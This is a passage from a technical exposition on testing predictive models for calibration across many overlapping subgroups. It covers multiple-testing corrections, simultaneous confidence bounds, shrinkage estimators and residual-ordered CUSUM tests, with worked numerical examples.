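All groups must share the same redrawn outcomes. A case that belongs to 50 groups then has the same outcome in all 50, as it does in the real data. Redrawing outcomes separately for each group would make the groups independent, and the correction would no longer benefit from their overlap.

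With 999 redraws, the smallest adjusted p-value this method can produce is 0.001, which is low enough. Simulating each group's p-value separately and then applying Bonferroni's correction would take at least 19,999 redraws, because an individual p-value must be able to fall to 0.00005. For the Orange County test set, 999 redraws would take fewer than three billion additions, which is manageable on a laptop. Since the method is practical and less conservative than Bonferroni's correction, MCGrad was not limited to using Bonferroni or no correction.

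A joint normal distribution can replace the simulation when the sample is large. In *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints*, Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues (2020) tested this approach by comparing two treatments in a population and its subgroups. The approach was always less conservative than Bonferroni's correction, but with small samples its familywise error rate rose above the intended 5%. Using t distributions matched to the size of each group brought the rate close to 5%.

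Small groups cause a different problem in the simulation, because dividing by σ makes the statistics comparable only in large samples. In the earlier example, a calibrated group of ten cases with score 0.01 exceeds 6σ with probability 0.4%. If the list includes 15 such groups with no members in common, at least one of them exceeds 6σ in 6% of redraws. The 5% threshold for the maximum is then above 6 for every group on the list, including large groups for which 4.37 would be enough. The familywise error rate is still correct, but the test has less power. Two remedies are to leave out groups with a very small sum of f(1 − f), and to convert each group's statistic to its own simulated p-value before looking for the most extreme group.

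The simulation also has a stepwise version, which Westfall and Young introduced in 1993 and Romano and Wolf developed further in 2005. It compares the worst group with the simulated maximum over all groups, the second worst with the maximum over all groups except the worst, and so on. If the groups are in order from the largest H/σ to the smallest, the p-value at step k is

pₖ = (1 + number of redraws where the maximum over groups k to G is at least the real Hₖ/σₖ) / (N + 1)

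The adjusted p-value of group k is the largest of p₁ to pₖ, so no group gets a smaller adjusted p-value than a group with a larger ratio. The procedure shortens the list of groups at each step, as Holm's does, and also benefits from the overlap between groups.

Wang's results for the HIV trial show how much each part contributes. Wang tested whether adding a second drug raised patients' immune cell counts, in two comparisons with slightly different lists of groups. The table gives the number of groups in which each method confirmed a benefit, with a familywise error rate of 2.5%:

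| Method | First drug, 221 groups | Second drug, 223 groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 212 | 170 |
| Holm | 179 | 62 |
| Simulated maximum, one step | 172 | 68 |
| Simulated maximum, stepwise | 188 | 73 |

The stepwise simulation, which here redraws the assignment of patients to treatments, did best of the three corrections in both comparisons. The first drug had a strong effect almost everywhere, so shrinking the list mattered more than allowing for overlap, and Holm's procedure did better than the one-step simulation. For the second drug, Holm's procedure came last.

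### Controlling the share of false alarms

Someone who screens thousands of groups may accept a few false alarms as long as most flagged groups are really miscalibrated. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, where the share counts as zero if no groups are flagged. If every group is calibrated, any flag is a false alarm, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate; otherwise it is usually lower.

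Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard procedure in 1995. We sort the p-values, find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/G, and flag the first k groups. For the four p-values above, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The procedure flags three groups, while Holm's procedure flags two and Bonferroni's correction flags one.

The original proof assumes independent tests. Later work extended it to certain kinds of positive dependence, but calibration tests on overlapping groups may not meet those conditions. A version that works under any dependence divides the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 groups.

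Overlap also makes the false discovery rate harder to interpret. Suppose the model makes one serious error, and 100 of the 1,000 groups contain enough of the affected people to be clearly miscalibrated. Flagging those 100 groups raises the p-value limit for the next group to 101 × 0.00005, or about 0.005, so that group needs a ratio of only 3.2 instead of 4.37. On average, four or five of the 900 calibrated groups will pass, which keeps false flags below 5% of the total, as intended. But the 100 correct flags all describe the same error, so if an engineer counts them as one finding, most of the findings are false.

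False alarms in overlapping groups also come in clusters. It may be that most samples have none and a few have dozens, so the share of false alarms in any one sample can be far from the average that the procedure controls.

Medical statisticians have proposed another error rate for overlapping groups. The population-wise error rate is the probability that a randomly chosen person belongs to at least one group with a false alarm. If 1,000 groups do not overlap, each person belongs to only one, so testing every group at the 5% level keeps this rate at or below 5% with no correction. A correction is still necessary when each person belongs to many groups. Controlling this rate suits decisions that affect each person separately, such as whether to adjust their score, but it does not limit the chance of a false alarm in at least one group.

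### What the correction costs

A stricter threshold requires more data or a larger error. The table shows the cost for scores near 0.5, if the error is the same for everyone in a group:

| Independent tests | Critical value of H/σ | Cases for a gap of 0.1 | Gap for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 156 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 3.23 | 260 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3.84 | 368 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 4.37 | 477 | 0.22 |
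| 10,000 | 4.85 | 587 | 0.24 |

The last two columns give the point at which the gap would reach the critical value without noise. The odds of detection there are somewhat better than even, because noise adds to the range of the running total. A group on a list of 1,000 therefore needs about three times as many cases as one we test alone. Most of that increase comes from the first few dozen groups. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 groups raises the requirement by less than a quarter.

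All 477 cases must come from the group, so a group with 1% of the population needs a total sample of 47,700. MCGrad's estimate of the smallest detectable error is 5σ for the full population, so it is too low by a factor of about ten for an error confined to 1% of the population.

An error that affects everyone equally is easiest to detect in the full population. If H/σ is 4 there, it will be only about 2 in a group with a quarter of the cases. Wang similarly notes that in trials, no group is likely to pass a threshold near 3.5 when the overall effect is only about two standard errors. Wang recommends computing the effective number of tests before seeing outcomes, and using it with the size of the smallest group to decide whether a list of groups is worth testing.

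A tester can also divide the permitted error unequally. Suppose the tester allows 0.01 for the full population and splits the other 0.04 equally among the remaining 999 groups. The critical value for the full population falls from 4.37 to 3.02, while the value for the other groups rises only to 4.42. The familywise error rate is still at most 5%, provided the tester fixes the division before seeing the outcomes.

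Joint simulation recovers some of the lost power when the overlap is large. In Wang's simulation with 50 groups and an effective number of 12, the proposed method, which uses the overlap, confirmed a real effect in 50% of trials, compared with 33% for Holm's procedure. With an effective number of 46, the figures were 36% and 35%.

### Errors that cancel inside a group

The simulation makes a stronger assumption than that the model is calibrated in each group on the list. Redrawing each outcome from its score assumes that the model is also calibrated on every intersection of those groups. The two can differ. Suppose a population consists of four equally large cells, everyone has a score of 0.5, and the true rates are:

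| | Diabetes | No diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Men | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The true rate is 0.5 among women, men, people with diabetes and people without it. The model is calibrated in all four groups, but it is wrong by 0.2 for every combination of sex and diabetes status.

The test of a single group is still valid. If we draw women at random and know only that their score is 0.5, each outcome is still an event with probability 0.5. The variance of an outcome within a cell is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the difference between the two cells adds 0.2² = 0.04. The total is 0.25, the same as for a fair coin toss. Bonferroni's correction and Holm's procedure use only these single-group p-values, so they still limit the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

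The joint simulation also depends on the correlations between groups, which can be wrong when the cells are miscalibrated. The correlation between two groups comes from the squared residuals of the people they share. The simulated correlations are right in this example because a score of 0.5 always gives a squared residual of 0.25, but they may be wrong with other scores.

Suppose everyone has a score of 0.2, and the true rates are 0.4 in the two cells that had 0.7 and zero in the two that had 0.3. All four groups are still calibrated. The simulation uses a correlation of 0.5 between the mean residuals of women and of people with diabetes, but the actual correlation is 0.875. Between women and people without diabetes, it is 0.125. The simulated threshold is therefore stricter than necessary if we test only the first pair, and slightly too lenient if we test only the second, with a familywise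 error rate of about 5.3% instead of 5%.

With many groups, the excess over the intended error rate could be larger. But each single-group test is still valid, so the familywise error rate cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities. For 221 groups with an effective number of 100, that sum is about 2.2 times the intended rate.

Clinical trials have the same problem when a treatment helps some members of a group and harms others, and it can be much more serious there. Luschei and Brannath (2025), in *Family-wise error rate control in clinical trials with overlapping populations*, give an example with two overlapping populations in which the average effect is zero. The treatment has an effect of +4 for one sixth of all patients and −1 for two thirds. If a trial enrols slightly too many of the patients who benefit, the treatment appears to work. The standard method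 ignores this variation because it treats the number of patients of each type as fixed. In trials of 250 to 1,000 patients, its familywise error rate was 18% to 19% instead of the intended 2.5%.

The usual calibration test avoids that mistake because f(1 − f) already includes the variation between cells. A tester who estimated σ from the outcome rates within each cell would make the mistake again, and in the four-cell example would get a variance of 0.21 instead of 0.25.

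Wang studies the version of the problem that carries over. The counterpart of redrawing outcomes is randomly reassigning patients to treatments and recomputing every statistic. This is exact if the treatment changes nobody's outcome, but not if its effect is only zero on average. In one example with 50 overlapping groups, and three patients on the new treatment for every one on the old, random reassignment makes the groups look more alike than they are. Its familywise error rate approaches 6.4% instead of 2.5% as the sample grows.

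Wang's solution adds a second method, a multiplier bootstrap. For calibration, this would mean multiplying each case's actual residual by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same number in every group that contains the case. The correlations then come from the actual residuals, so the model need not be calibrated in the cells. However, this works only in large samples. In a simulation with 200 patients and 1,497 groups, the bootstrap alone produced false claims in 40% of trials in which the treatment had no effect.

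Wang therefore flags a group only if both methods do, which reduced the false claims to 2.6%. In trials with equal numbers on each treatment, requiring both reduces power very little in large samples. The rule is still imperfect in small groups, with an error rate of 4.1% for yes-or-no outcomes and about 23 control patients per group.

Applied to calibration, the corrections limit the familywise error rate as follows:

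| Method | Calibrated in every cell | Calibrated only in the listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | at most 5% | at most 5% |
| Redrawn outcomes, joint maximum | at most 5% | can exceed 5% |
| Multiplier bootstrap, joint maximum | about 5% in large samples | about 5% in large samples |
| Both joint methods must agree | at most 5% | about 5% in large samples |

The first row assumes valid p-values for the individual groups, which the large-sample formula may not provide when groups are small. The table also assumes that the sample represents the population. If a survey deliberately oversamples women with diabetes, the predictions for women as a group will look miscalibrated unless the survey weights correct for it.

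None of these methods will find the errors in the four cells, since the cells are not on the list. Adding the cells to the list makes the errors easy to find. With 400 people, each cell has about 100, so a gap of 0.2 is four standard deviations, which exceeds the critical value of 3.2 for nine groups, including the full population.

### What a flagged group means

Some tests can show that a model is miscalibrated for at least one group without showing which one. Suppose 80 of 1,000 groups have p-values below 0.05, when we would expect 50 if the model were calibrated. If the tests were independent, this would be strong evidence of miscalibration somewhere, but it would not identify the groups. The count is harder to interpret when groups overlap. If all 1,000 were nearly the same group, a calibrated model would usually produce no p-values below 0.05, but in 5% of samples it would produce almost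 1,000. Joint simulation can also give the null distribution of the count.

Bonferroni's correction, Holm's procedure and the simulated maximum support claims about particular groups. With at least 95% probability, none of the groups they flag is a false alarm, even if the model is badly miscalibrated in other groups. In the simulation, each group's statistic uses only its own members, so errors outside the group cannot raise it. But a false alarm in the simulation means flagging a group in which the model is calibrated in every cell, so a flag from the simulation alone shows, strictly speaking, only that the model is wrong for some people in the group. Luschei and Brannath point out the same limitation in trials, where rejecting the stronger hypothesis of no benefit in any subgroup shows a benefit in at least one without identifying which.

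A group can be correctly flagged without being the source of the error. Suppose the scores are 0.10 too low for 2,500 people with diabetes and correct for the other 7,500. If half of each set are women, the mean residual among all 5,000 women is 0.025. Flagging women is correct because the scores are miscalibrated for them as a group, even though the scores are calibrated for women without diabetes. In one set of Wang's simulations, a single group with a real effect led to about 15 correct confirmations per trial because many other groups overlapped with it.

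Flagging only one of two groups also does not show that the groups differ. In the HIV trial, Wang confirmed a benefit of the second drug for patients under 40 but not for older ones. The estimated gains were 41 and 22 cells per cubic millimetre, and the p-value for the difference was 0.17. Suppose one group has a calibration gap of 0.05, another has a gap of 0.03, and σ is 0.01 for both. Only the first gap passes a threshold of 4.37σ. But if the groups do not overlap, the difference of 0.02 is about 1.4 standard deviations, so the data do not show that the model is worse for the first group.

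## Estimating how large the worst group's error is

A corrected p-value shows whether the worst group's result could be due to chance, but not how large that group's error is. The measured error tends to overstate the true error, because a group often ranks worst partly by chance.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives scores near 0.5 to 20,000 people in 200 separate groups of 100. The Kuiper statistic H of a single group averages about 0.075, but the largest of the 200 values is typically about 0.16. If we draw 100 new people from the group with that value, their H will average about 0.075 again. Scaling by σ does not help here because the groups are the same size, so every value is divided by the same number.

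### Why the largest value is too high

The mean residual is easier to analyse than H because a single group's estimate is right on average, but the largest of many such estimates can be too high on average. In every sample, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for the truly worst group. That group's estimate equals its true error on average, so the largest estimate is at least that high on average, and higher if another group's estimate sometimes exceeds it by chance.

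The bias remains when groups really differ. Suppose the true mean residuals of the 200 groups are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, equal to each group's σ. The largest measured value then averages 0.19, but the true value for that group averages only 0.10. The group with the largest true value is often a different one, and its true value averages 0.14.

On new data, the selected group's mean residual will therefore fall from 0.19 to about 0.10 even if nobody changes the model. If an engineer retrains the model for that group and sees such a fall, it is not evidence that the retraining helped. With 10,000 cases per group, σ is 0.005 and the bias almost disappears.

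The same problem affects other summaries of how much groups differ. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six of them, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the average distance from the mean and the variance. In simulations that split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures were too high on average, and the bias grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem to treat 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups even when the true differences are the same.

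For the variance between separate groups, the bias has a simple formula:

E[measured variance] = true variance + average of σₖ²

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. In the example with 200 calibrated groups, the measured variance of the mean residuals averages 0.0025, all of which is noise.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance. In 1,000 simulations, no interval contained the true value of zero. The original sample already contains noise, and each bootstrap resample adds more. When they subtracted both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero. When true performance differed between the groups, the second correction raised coverage from 67.6% to 94.9%.

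The corrected variance describes the overall spread, but it does not identify the worst group or limit its error.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a confidence bound for every group on a list, with a chosen probability that all the bounds are correct together. An auditor can therefore pick the worst group after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

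Their method applies to the average of any bounded measure of performance. For calibration, the measure is the residual Y − f(X) and the target is zero. Write ε(G) for the true mean residual of group G and ε̂(G) for the measured one. If we knew how far ε̂ could be from ε in any group on the list, we could subtract that distance from every measured value. The bootstrap estimates the distance by treating the sample as the population and measuring how far resampled values fall from ε̂. This avoids the problem that Lum and colleagues describe, because it resamples the deviations and not the maximum itself.

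A single distance for all groups would be nearly useless, because the smallest groups would determine it. Cherian and Candès therefore weight each deviation by the group's size. P(G) is the group's share of the sample, an asterisk marks values from a resample, and s(G) is a scaling factor:

1. Draw n cases from the sample with replacement.
2. Compute P\*(G) and ε\*(G) for every group.
3. Record the largest value over all groups of P(G) P\*(G) (ε\*(G) − ε̂(G)) / s(G).
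4. Repeat this many times (500 in their experiments), and let t be the 95th percentile of the recorded values.
5. The lower bound for each group is ε̂(G) − t s(G)/P(G)².

Reversing the signs gives upper bounds, and using absolute deviations gives intervals.

The choice of s(G) determines which groups get useful bounds. If s(G) is 1 for every group, the margin is t/P(G)², so a group with 1% of the cases has a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 10%. Sampling noise is only about three times as large. The rescaled version uses

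s(G) = max(P(G), p₀)^(3/2) × (standard deviation of the residuals)

where p₀ is a minimum share, such as 1%. Above that share, the margin is proportional to 1/√P(G), as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below it, the margin again grows as 1/P(G)², so a group with 0.1% of the cases has a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 1%. The procedure lets users ask about tiny groups but tells them almost nothing. It needs the minimum because the bootstrap is unreliable when a few cases can dominate the maximum.

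A more elaborate version uses each group's own standard deviation. Cherian and Candès usually advise against it because the extra estimates can make the bounds less reliable in small samples. For calibration, though, a common standard deviation gives groups with scores near 0 or 1 wider margins than necessary.

The guarantee requires independent cases, a bounded measure that varies within at least one group, and a list of groups with finite VC dimension. Residuals are bounded because they always lie between −1 and 1, and any finite list of groups has finite VC dimension. As the sample grows, the probability that all the bounds hold approaches exactly the chosen level, whatever the population and however the groups overlap. The bounds apply to one fixed model. They do not carry over to a retrained version because such methods leave out the uncertainty that comes from a model's training data,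 as Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) point out in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*.

The bounds fail somewhat too often in small samples. Cherian and Candès tested 90% bounds on the squared error of a simple regression model over overlapping ranges of its input. All the rescaled bounds held simultaneously in 81% of trials with 200 cases and in 88% with 1,600 cases. Rescaling made the bounds much more informative. With 1,600 cases, the rescaled bounds could be used to confirm that the error was below 0.5 in 74% of the ranges where this was true, compared with 38% without rescaling.

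### Flagging and certifying groups

An auditor can flag a group if its whole interval lies outside a tolerated range, and certify it if the whole interval lies inside. Groups whose intervals cross the edge of the range remain undecided.

In the example with 200 calibrated groups of 100 cases each, 95% intervals that hold for all groups extend about 0.18 either side of the measured mean residual. The largest absolute mean residual is typically about 0.15, so no group is flagged even with a tolerance of zero, but the interval for the worst group still includes errors as large as 0.33. A perfectly calibrated group would need about 1,900 cases to have an even chance of being certified as having an error of at most 0.05.

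Cherian and Candès applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. They compared how often defendants with a high-risk label reoffended, which checks calibration at one end of the score range. From data on 2,525 Black and white defendants with that label, they concluded with 90% confidence that the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

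They accept a weaker guarantee for flagging, controlling the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, they flag three groups whose high-risk members reoffended at a rate at least 5 points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. These groups are nested, so the three flags may reflect a single problem.

Cherian and Candès's proof for this procedure covers separate groups, or overlapping groups with a yes-or-no measure. It does not cover mean residuals in overlapping groups, because residuals take many values. They expect the procedure to work more widely, and in their simulations the false discovery rate stayed well below the limit even when the assumptions failed.

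### From the mean residual to the calibration curve

Errors at different scores can cancel in a group's mean residual, so a bound on the mean does not limit them. To bound the whole calibration curve, Cherian and Candès split every group by score and treat each combination of group and score as a separate group. The bound on an original group's calibration error is then the largest absolute value in any of the intervals for its scores.

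Measuring the error in each score bin of each group takes much more data. If 200 groups of 100 cases each have scores spread over ten bins, there are 2,000 combinations of group and bin, with about ten cases in each. For scores near 0.5, the margin of error grows from 0.18 to about 0.67, which is too wide to be useful. If a model's scores are continuous, they have to be binned, and errors can still cancel within a bin.

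If a bound on the cutoff error is enough, we can use the Kuiper statistic instead, which takes less work. We only have to raise the earlier 95% noise limit for H, 1.25/√n, to cover all the groups at once. For 200 separate groups of 100, it rises from 0.125 to about 0.20. If the largest H is 0.16, the worst group's cutoff error is therefore between 0 and 0.36. This interval is also wide, but it allows for errors that change sign and requires no bins. It does not limit the error at any particular score.

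### Measuring the selected group again

The simplest way to remove the selection bias is to choose the worst group on one sample and measure its error on another. The new cases weren't used to choose the group, so an ordinary confidence interval is valid. For 100 new cases with scores near 0.5, the interval extends 0.10 on either side of the mean residual, rather than 0.18. H is still biased upward on the new sample, so a value of 0.075 in a group of this size is not evidence of miscalibration.

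This works best when the auditor can collect new data for one group only. With 1,000 new cases, the interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the estimate. The same precision for all 200 groups would take 200,000 cases, even without a correction for the number of groups.

Splitting an existing sample is less attractive because it makes the choice of group noisier. In the example with real differences between groups, choosing with half the data means using 50 cases per group instead of 100, which lowers the selected group's true mean residual from 0.10 to 0.08 on average. The second half estimates that residual without bias, but the worst group's true mean residual averages 0.14. A fresh sample therefore gives an unbiased estimate for the selected group but usually an underestimate for the worst one.

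### Borrowing strength from other groups

If most groups have small errors, an extreme value in a small group is probably mostly noise. Shrinkage methods use this by pulling each group's estimate towards the average. The empirical Bayes version is

estimate = m + τ²/(τ² + σₖ²) × (measured value − m)

where m is the average over groups and τ² is the variance of their true values. The method estimates τ² from the data by subtracting noise from the measured variance, much as Lum and colleagues do. With τ = 0.05 and scores near 0.5, it keeps 96% of the measured deviation for a group of 2,500, half for a group of 100 and only 9% for a group of 10. In the example with real differences, it reduces the largest measured value from 0.19 to 0.10, which is what the selected group's true value averages.

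*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) also uses what groups have in common. Its regression predicts each group's result from attributes such as age, race and sex, and adds a separate term for every group. A penalty on the coefficients controls how much the estimates are pooled across groups. Without a penalty, each group keeps its own measured value, while a very large penalty gives every group the same estimate. The method uses cross-validation to choose a penalty between these extremes.

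They tested this on a model that predicts hospital readmission for diabetes patients. They drew samples of 5,000 from almost 74,000 admissions and divided each sample into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 cases. The full set of admissions supplied the true values. Their regression, empirical Bayes and a related method called James–Stein were all much more accurate than separate estimates, especially for small groups. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and, averaged over the groups, contained the true value about as often as they should.

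Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, instead model the distribution of the scores, given the outcome and the person's characteristics, and derive performance measures from it. In six simulated settings, at least one of their models beat the separate estimates, with the largest gains in small groups. But when the model omitted real interactions between characteristics, its estimates of one measure were much worse than the separate ones. A check on held-out data revealed the poor fit. The models' intervals were also slightly too narrow, a problem Herlihy and colleagues found in their own comparison too.

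Neither study measured calibration, which Miller and colleagues leave to future work. Herlihy and colleagues' regression needs an unbiased estimate for each group, so it can use mean residuals but not Kuiper statistics.

Shrinkage biases the estimates for unusual groups. Suppose 199 groups of 100 are perfectly calibrated and one has a true mean residual of 0.30. The estimate of τ² is then about 0.00045, so empirical Bayes keeps only 15% of each deviation and gives an estimate of about 0.05 for the bad group. The interval that holds for all groups would run from 0.12 to 0.48, which excludes zero and so flags the group. Shrinkage lowers the average estimation error across groups, but an auditor looking for one badly served group may care more about the error for that group.

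Herlihy and colleagues saw the same pull towards the mean in speech recognition. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and the regression moved both groups' estimates towards the average. The pull was stronger when they treated the 105 speakers, rather than the 4,282 recordings, as independent.

Recent work tries to make the pooling more reliable. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) studies school test results by state and race. In its simulations, a standard hierarchical model gave precise but overconfident estimates. It proposes a method that gives up some precision so that its intervals contain the truth more often. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) addresses how much to smooth, using cross-validation that can compare smoothed estimates with estimates made separately for each group. In clinical trials,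 where readers tend to over-interpret extreme subgroup results, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) compares models that pool one patient characteristic at a time with models that include all of them together.

### Averaging over the worst groups

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the gap for the single worst group with the average gap over the worst groups that together make up a chosen share of the total weight. The term "conditional value-at-risk" comes from finance, where it measures extreme losses. With 200 equally weighted groups and a share of 5%, the average is taken over the ten worst groups. If the share covers only one group, the average equals the maximum gap.

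Testing whether the largest gap is zero or at least ε takes a number of cases proportional to G/ε² when there are G separate groups of equal size, because each group needs its own 1/ε² cases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead test the average gap over the share of groups with the largest gaps. For a fixed share and a fixed ε, their test needs only about √G cases, which for a million groups is about 1,000 times fewer, ignoring constants. They also prove that no test of this average can succeed with fewer than about √G cases when the groups have equal weight and the cases come from a random sample.

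The test can work with fewer cases than groups because it uses pairs of cases from the same group. The product of a pair's two outcomes equals, on average, the square of that group's rate. Averaging over groups and subtracting the square of the overall rate gives the variance between groups, without the upward bias. A random sample of 10,000 people from a million equal groups contains about 50 such pairs. If the auditor can instead pick groups at random and collect two cases from each, the number of cases required does not depend on G.

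The improvement comes from the pairs, not from averaging a few extreme values. In the example with 200 calibrated groups, the ten largest absolute mean residuals average 0.12, hardly better than the maximum of 0.15.

In simulations with 1,024 groups, the new test separated fair from unfair models much better than a test based on the maximum. But a fifth of the groups had an outcome rate of 0.05 instead of 0.5, and an average works well when differences are that widespread. If instead one of 200 groups has an error of 0.30 and the rest have none, the average over the ten worst is only 0.03.

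The method also only tests for a difference, distinguishing between none and one of at least ε. It does not estimate the difference's size or identify the groups. The proofs cover only yes-or-no measures, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave multicalibration to future work.

The same idea can still help with mean residuals when every group has a reasonable number of cases. Averaging the products of residuals from different people in the same group estimates the average squared error over groups. For 200 calibrated groups of 100, the estimate is close to zero, and the data are compatible with a true value of up to about 0.0005. This limits the typical error to about 0.02 and the average error over the ten worst groups to 0.10. A single group could still be wrong by 0.32, which is almost the same limit as the bounds for individual groups.

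## Testing groups found by searching the data

The methods so far start from a list of groups that people wrote or a computer generated from the features, as in the random splits of Guy and colleagues. If the model is wrong for a group that isn't on the list, someone has to search for that group, and both the search and the test that follows become harder.

### Why the search is hard

Finding a miscalibrated group amounts to predicting the residuals. If the scores are too low for women under 40 with diabetes, their residuals average more than zero, so a rule that picks them out is correlated with the residuals. Conversely, any rule correlated with the residuals picks out some people for whom the model is wrong.

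Computer scientists call the general problem weak agnostic learning. The input is a collection of yes-or-no rules and a set of cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some rule in the collection has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, a weak agnostic learner must return a rule with a correlation of at least τ, a smaller positive number. The returned rule may come from outside the collection. "Agnostic" means that the labels need not follow any of the rules closely, and "weak" means that the returned rule's correlation may be much lower than the best correlation.

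Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this problem is about as hard as multicalibration. A fast weak agnostic learner for a collection of groups gives a fast way to train a model that is multicalibrated on the large groups in it, and vice versa. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case training time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. In independent work published in 2018, Kearns, Neel and colleagues connected agnostic learning to auditing, their term for the search for groups on which a model violates other fairness criteria, such as equal error rates.

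Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Twenty yes-or-no features define about 3.5 billion groups, and 40 features define about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. By the earlier formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, measuring every group's mean residual to within 0.05 takes about 5,100 cases per group with 20 features and 9,500 with 40. But a computer that checks a billion groups per second would need 3.5 seconds to check every group with 20 features and 385 years with 40.

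These results are about the worst case. In practice, errors often follow simple patterns that ordinary machine learning finds quickly. Still, a search that finds no miscalibrated group is weak evidence that none exists. If the search does find one, it is easy to check on new data.

### Searching and testing on the same data

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 people a score of 0.5, and 20 of them live in each of the 50 US states. A tester looks at the outcomes and forms a group from all the states where more than half of the 20 people had the event. On average, the mean residual of this group is about 4.3 standard deviations above zero. The ordinary p-value for such a result is 0.00002, even though the model is calibrated.

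Bonferroni's correction for all 2⁵⁰ possible groups of states sets a threshold of more than eight standard deviations, which is much too strict because most of the groups overlap heavily. Redrawing the outcomes many times and repeating the whole search each time gives a threshold between five and six. The tester can also search one part of the data and test on the rest, which needs no correction if the search produces a single group.

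### Ordering cases by their predicted residuals

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, combine data splitting with redrawn outcomes. They test whether a model is strongly calibrated, meaning that the score equals the true probability for every combination of features. No finite sample can confirm this, but a sample can provide strong evidence against it. The test for scores that are too low works as follows:

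1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit several models that predict a case's residual.
3. For each residual model, sort the test cases from the largest predicted residual to the smallest, leaving out negative predictions.
4. Go down the list and add up the actual residuals, each multiplied by the predicted one.
5. Record the highest total that any residual model reaches at any point in its list.
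6. Redraw the test outcomes from the scores, and repeat steps 4 and 5 with the same residual models. Do this many times, and reject if the real maximum is above the 95th percentile of the redrawn ones.

Here is step 4 for one residual model and four test cases:

| Predicted residual | Score | Outcome | Actual residual | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
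| 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The maximum is 0.28. Redrawn outcomes reach that value only if the event happens in both of the first two cases, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5, so the p-value is 0.20.

The running total is a CUSUM (cumulative sum), a tool from industrial quality control for detecting when a process changes. The Kuiper statistic also uses a running total, but it orders people by score, so it misses errors that cancel among people with the same score. Ordering by predicted residual puts the people whose scores seem too low next to each other, whatever those scores are. Stopping at the highest point keeps the rest of the population from diluting the error.

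### Why the test is valid, and what it costs

The residual models and the order of the cases don't depend on the test outcomes, so the earlier argument for redrawn outcomes applies. If the audited model is strongly calibrated, the test rejects at most 5% of the time for any sample size. This is true even if the residual models are useless, although the test will then have little power.

The test can also allow a tolerance δ. The null hypothesis is then that nobody's true probability exceeds their score by more than δ. In the formula, f(x) + δ, capped at 1, replaces the score both in the residuals and in the redrawing:

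T = max over g and γ of Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ) − δ) · g(xᵢ) · 1{g(xᵢ) ≥ γ}

Here g is a residual model, γ is a threshold of zero or more, and the last factor is 1 for cases above the threshold and 0 for the others.

Of all the sets of true probabilities this hypothesis allows, f(x) + δ tends to produce the largest statistic. Suppose we draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each case, and the event happens if the number is at most the case's probability. With the same random numbers, every event that happens under the true probabilities also happens under f(x) + δ, because those probabilities are at least as high. The weights g(x) are never negative, so the extra events can only raise the running totals. Redrawing outcomes from f(x) + δ therefore gives a threshold that is high enough for every set of probabilities the hypothesis allows.

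A tolerance reduces a test's power. If a group's true rate is 0.10 above its scores, a tolerance of 0.05 leaves only half of the error to detect, so detecting it takes about four times as many cases.

A two-sided version sorts the cases by the absolute size of the predicted residual. It redraws outcomes from f(x) + δ where a residual model predicts that the score is too low and from f(x) − δ where it predicts that the score is too high. This version also controls Type I error in finite samples but is more conservative.

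Trying many residual models is cheap. Feng and colleagues bound the critical value, as an average per case, by a constant times

√( log( L(n₂ + 1)/α ) / n₂ )

where L is the number of residual models, n₂ is the number of test cases and α is the significance level. The number of models enters only through a logarithm, for the same reason as the number of groups in the earlier sample-size bounds. With 1,000 test cases and α = 0.05, the bound is 11% higher for ten models than for one, and 21% higher for 100. Choosing the best residual model within the training part would avoid this cost, but with little data that choice is often wrong.

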